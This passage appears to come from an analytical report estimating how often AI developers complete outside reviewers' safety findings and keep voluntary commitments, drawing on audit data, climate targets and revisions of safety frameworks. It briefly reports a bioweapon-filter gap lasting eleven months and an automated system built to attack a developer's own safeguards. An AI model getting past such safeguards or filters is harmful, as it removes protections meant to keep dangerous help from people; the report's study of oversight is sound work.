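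Technical controls take longer and are easy to leave half finished. Agencies eventually complete most of GAO's cybersecurity recommendations, but after two years Colorado's IT agency had proof of finishing only a few of its own. A control can also work in most places and be missing in one. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that one such gap lasted eleven months. Anthropic did, however, build an automated system for attacking its own safeguards almost three months ahead of schedule. The company says the system matched or beat the best outside attacker in all 24 comparisons.

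A limit on training or release is the hardest request to carry out, as the weakened pledges to pause suggest, because a developer may have to give up revenue or a lead over competitors. The chance in the table doesn't rise in the second year because a limit counts only if the developer keeps it in force. Some developers would adopt a limit late, but others would drop one they had adopted early.

#### From 24 months to 12

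The 12-month rate for an average finding lies between two extremes. If developers finish the same share of what remains each year, a rate of 45 percent after two years implies 26 percent after one (1 − √0.55). If they do nearly everything early, as in the high estimate for GAO, the 12-month rate is 42 percent (45 × 56 ÷ 60). The midpoint is 34 percent, rounded to 35 in the table.

Deadlines don't help much in choosing between the extremes. ANAO found that the National Indigenous Australians Agency set deadlines for seven of its 11 audit recommendations and met the original deadline for one.

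#### The probabilities

The reported columns use what the developer reports, and the verified columns use what a reviewer with access has checked. The ranges in brackets cover the middle 80 percent of developers, assuming a concentration of 3, and are rounded to the nearest five points.

| Type of action | Reported, 12 months | Reported, 24 months | Verified, 12 months | Verified, 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
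| Publish a document | 60% (25–90) | 70% (35–95) | 55% (20–90) | 65% (30–95) |
| Change a procedure | 60% (25–90) | 80% (50–100) | 35% (5–70) | 45% (10–80) |
| Build a technical control | 40% (10–75) | 70% (35–95) | 20% (0–50) | 35% (5–70) |
| Accept a limit on training or release | 25% (0–60) | 25% (0–60) | 15% (0–40) | 15% (0–40) |

The reported figures are the verified figures divided by the share of claims that would prove true. That share is 58 percent for procedures and limits, an assumed 90 percent for documents, and an assumed 50 percent for technical controls. Developers may report a changed procedure more often than a published document, because anyone can check whether a document exists, which makes it hard to claim one too early.

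The figures in the verified columns apply only if somebody checks. If no reviewer has arranged to return, there is perhaps a 50 percent chance that one will do so in time, which lowers the 24-month figure for a procedure from 45 to about 23 percent. The figures for documents need no such reduction if the documents are public. The reviewer also needs enough access. Jurkovic and colleagues based their October 2026 review solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, which would not be enough to confirm that a log of safety settings works.

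| Step | Effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 49% after 24 months | Data from seven audits |
| Adjustment for companies | Down to 45% | Data from Meta, with a judged weight |
| Shorter deadline | 45% becomes 35% | Midpoint of two assumed patterns |
| Type of action | Up 20 points to down 30 | Mostly judgement |
| True share of reported completions | 58% for procedures | Data from 72 claims, applied by judgement to companies |
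| No reviewer due to return | Multiply by 0.5 | Judgement |

The table leaves out named owners, deadlines and follow-up, all of which may predict completion. A forecaster who knows that the reviewer will check every quarter, or that nobody is responsible for the work, could adjust a figure by up to 10 points.

### Voluntary commitments

A company can fail to keep a voluntary commitment by breaking it or by withdrawing it first. A forecast therefore needs two steps:

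chance of being kept = chance of staying in force × chance of being kept if still in force

Corporate climate targets show how much the first step matters. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 firms whose targets for cutting emissions ended in 2020. Of these, 633 reached their target, 88 missed it, and 320 never disclosed the outcome:

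(721 ÷ 1,041) × (633 ÷ 721) = 0.69 × 0.88 = 61 percent

Counting only reported outcomes would have given a success rate of 88 percent. Some of the vanished targets were not failures, because firms had replaced them with more ambitious ones. The researchers could work out the results of some vanished targets from the firms' emissions, and about 37 percent of those firms had met theirs.

Firms also faced few consequences for missing a target. The media covered only three of the 88 failures, and the researchers found no significant stock market reaction. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, an earlier summary of the work by Lu, Kim and Jiang, urged monitors to pay particular attention to targets that disappear.

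#### How long AI developers' promises last

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive versions of AI developers' safety frameworks. Across 12 revisions by seven developers, 230 of the 536 commitments in the earlier versions (43 percent) were weakened, removed or moved to another document. For example, one version of Google DeepMind's framework illustrated its threshold for AI-accelerated research with a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace. The next version referred only to "historical rates" and gave no number.

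Revisions differ greatly in how many commitments they change. Anthropic weakened, removed or moved 56 of 69 commitments when it wrote version 3.0 of its policy, while Google DeepMind did the same to six of 39 in a smaller update. The 43 percent figure is too high for minor revisions, because Zhu left out most of Anthropic's minor revisions. In the one that Zhu traced, only five of 61 commitments changed materially.

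Zhu used language models for much of the classification, and no second person coded the changes independently. A weaker text also doesn't prove that a company's practice has weakened. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that a company could tighten its internal process while simplifying the public document.

Suppose that a developer has an 80 percent chance of making a substantial revision in any year. This is a judgement, since five of the 12 developers in Zhu's collection had published only one version and Anthropic had published nine. The chance that a commitment stays in force at full strength is then:

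- after 12 months, 1 − 0.8 × 0.43 = 66 percent
- after 24 months, 0.66² = 43 percent

A reasonable estimate for the second step is 50 percent, which is close to the White House average of 52 percent and about midway between the two Seoul rates of 38 and 63 percent. Multiplying the rates for the two steps gives 33 percent after 12 months (0.66 × 0.50) and 22 percent after 24 months (0.43 × 0.50).

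The chance that a company will keep a standing promise falls with time because the company has longer to withdraw it, whereas an accepted finding becomes more likely to be finished. The Seoul rates are a better guide for a one-off promise, such as publishing a report, because once the company has published the report, it has kept the promise even if it later changes its policy.

Some promises lasted, which these averages don't show. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, traces the commitment to pause through every version of the policy from 1.0 to 2.2. The commitment therefore lasted 29 months, from September 2023 to February 2026. Someone forecasting whether it would still be in force 24 months later should have said yes on the day it was made, but no in early 2025.

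Anthropic also acted on a conditional promise when the condition arose. In May 2025 it switched on stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and it says its policy pushed it to develop them (Anthropic, 2026).

Anyone scoring such promises needs to compare the old text with the new. Zhu found that in 64 percent of material changes, a reader could not tell from the company's own account what had changed and in which direction. The account was unclear by this standard for 70 percent of changes that weakened a commitment and 52 percent of those that strengthened one.

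### Objections to the comparison

#### Developers move faster than governments

A log that takes a federal department two years to set up might take an AI company two weeks. METR received a revised version of one Anthropic risk report 20 days after the date of the first. If developers acted on accepted findings twice as fast as agencies, they would reach the 24-month rate of 45 percent in 12 months, and after 24 months they would be where agencies are after four years. GAO's rate rises from about 50 percent after two years to at least 70 percent after four. The same proportional increase would bring developers from 45 percent to about 63 percent after 24 months (45 × 70 ÷ 50).

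That would be a bigger change than any other objection justifies, but the evidence for it comes mainly from documents and short tests. Meta also builds software quickly, yet it had completed none of 12 Oversight Board recommendations 8 to 10 months after replying to them. Staff still have to choose what to do first. Anthropic says it moved one phase of a long-term security project from May 15 to September 30, 2026 to free resources for more pressing security work.

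Speed may also change which findings a developer formally accepts. In Australia, ANAO saw improvements during 89 percent of its 2024–25 audits, before it had published any recommendations. A fast developer may fix the simple problems during the review, so that the findings it formally accepts are the harder ones.

#### Developers face stronger competition

Competition could push AI developers' completion rates below those of agencies, which have no rivals. When Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Anthropic's stated reason was that one company may be unable to provide some of the strictest safeguards without help from governments or the rest of the industry.

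According to the same explanation, a company could maintain the earlier safeguards against weapons even if its competitors did not. The effect of competition therefore depends on how much acting on a finding would burden the company. Logging changes to a safety setting takes some engineers' time but delays no product, while a limit on release can make a company lose its lead. The table already gives limits a much lower rate, so subtracting more points for competition in every row would count its effect twice. Competition could still matter for a technical control that makes a model slower or more expensive to run.

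#### Findings expire when a model is replaced

METR's November 2026 review covered models that Anthropic had as of July 15, almost four months earlier. A reviewer's request for another test of a model may no longer make sense if the developer retires that model.

Governments face a milder version of this. Between April and August 2024, ministers in Australia answered 2,464 old parliamentary recommendations with a standard reply that too much time had passed for a proper response. The ministers had not accepted those recommendations, but the episode shows how delay can let a government avoid dealing with an awkward request.

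Suppose a developer accepts ten findings, completes four, and retires the model that three of the others were about. Its completion rate is 40 percent if those three count as failures and 57 percent (4 ÷ 7) if they are left out. A fair rule is to drop a finding only if the defect disappeared with the model. A finding that the developer lacked a test for one model's knowledge of laboratory work should carry over to the model's successor, and so should a finding about a gap in the company's monitoring. The probabilities in the table are for findings that remain relevant.

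#### Few accepted findings are public

Hidden findings can distort the update. Take the developer that completed four of five checked findings, and suppose it had accepted another five that nobody outside knows about. If it completed none of those, the forecast should have been:

(3 × 0.45 + 4) ÷ (3 + 10) = 41 percent

That is the worst case, 26 points below the 67 percent calculated from the visible findings. The five hidden findings might have been handled just as well as the visible ones. But the update should use a developer's record only if the reviewer states the total number of findings.

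Recent cases show how little outsiders may get to see. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about faster AI research, and a committee of the British parliament asked why. White (2026) replied for the company on December 4, 2026, that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the missing material. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic's agreement with the conclusions shouldn't count as an accepted finding, since it doesn't commit the company to any particular action.

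### A developer with ten accepted findings

A hypothetical developer accepts ten findings from an outside reviewer, who will return after 12 and 24 months. In two of them the reviewer asks it to publish something, in four to change a procedure, in three to build a technical control, and in one to limit the release of certain models. Multiplying the number of findings of each type by the probabilities above gives the expected results after 24 months.

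| Type of action | Accepted | Reported complete | Verified complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a document | 2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Change a procedure | 4 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Build a technical control | 3 | 2.1 | 1.05 |
| Accept a limit on release | 1 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Total | 10 | 6.95 | 4.3 |

The developer would probably report about seven findings complete, and the reviewer would confirm about four. After 12 months, the developer would report about five and the reviewer would confirm about three.

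The result for a single developer could be very different, because findings at one company tend to be completed or left incomplete together. With a concentration of 3, there is about an 80 percent chance that the reviewer confirms between one and eight of the ten findings as complete, and a 9 percent chance that none are complete. If the ten outcomes were independent, the likely range would be about two to six.

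Suppose that after 12 months the reviewer checks both documents and three of the procedures, and confirms four of the five. The table predicted 43 percent for this group ((2 × 0.55 + 3 × 0.35) ÷ 5), and the update raises it to:

(3 × 0.43 + 4) ÷ 8 = 66 percent

The five findings that the reviewer has not yet checked need a lower estimate than 66 percent, because they include all the technical controls and the limit on release. Their average in the table is 33 percent after 24 months. One way to adjust that average for the first group's better results is to use the odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The first group's odds rose from 0.43 ÷ 0.57 to 0.66 ÷ 0.34, a factor of about 2.6. Raising the second group's odds by the same factor gives 56 percent. The reviewer should now expect about 2.8 more completions, for a total of 6.8 instead of 4.3.

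If the reviewer's contract had ended after the first visit to write the report, the developer might still announce seven completions. Outsiders could check the published documents for themselves. With a 50 percent chance that someone else verified the rest in time, the expected number of confirmed completions after 24 months would be:

1.3 + 0.5 × (1.8 + 1.05 + 0.15) = 2.8
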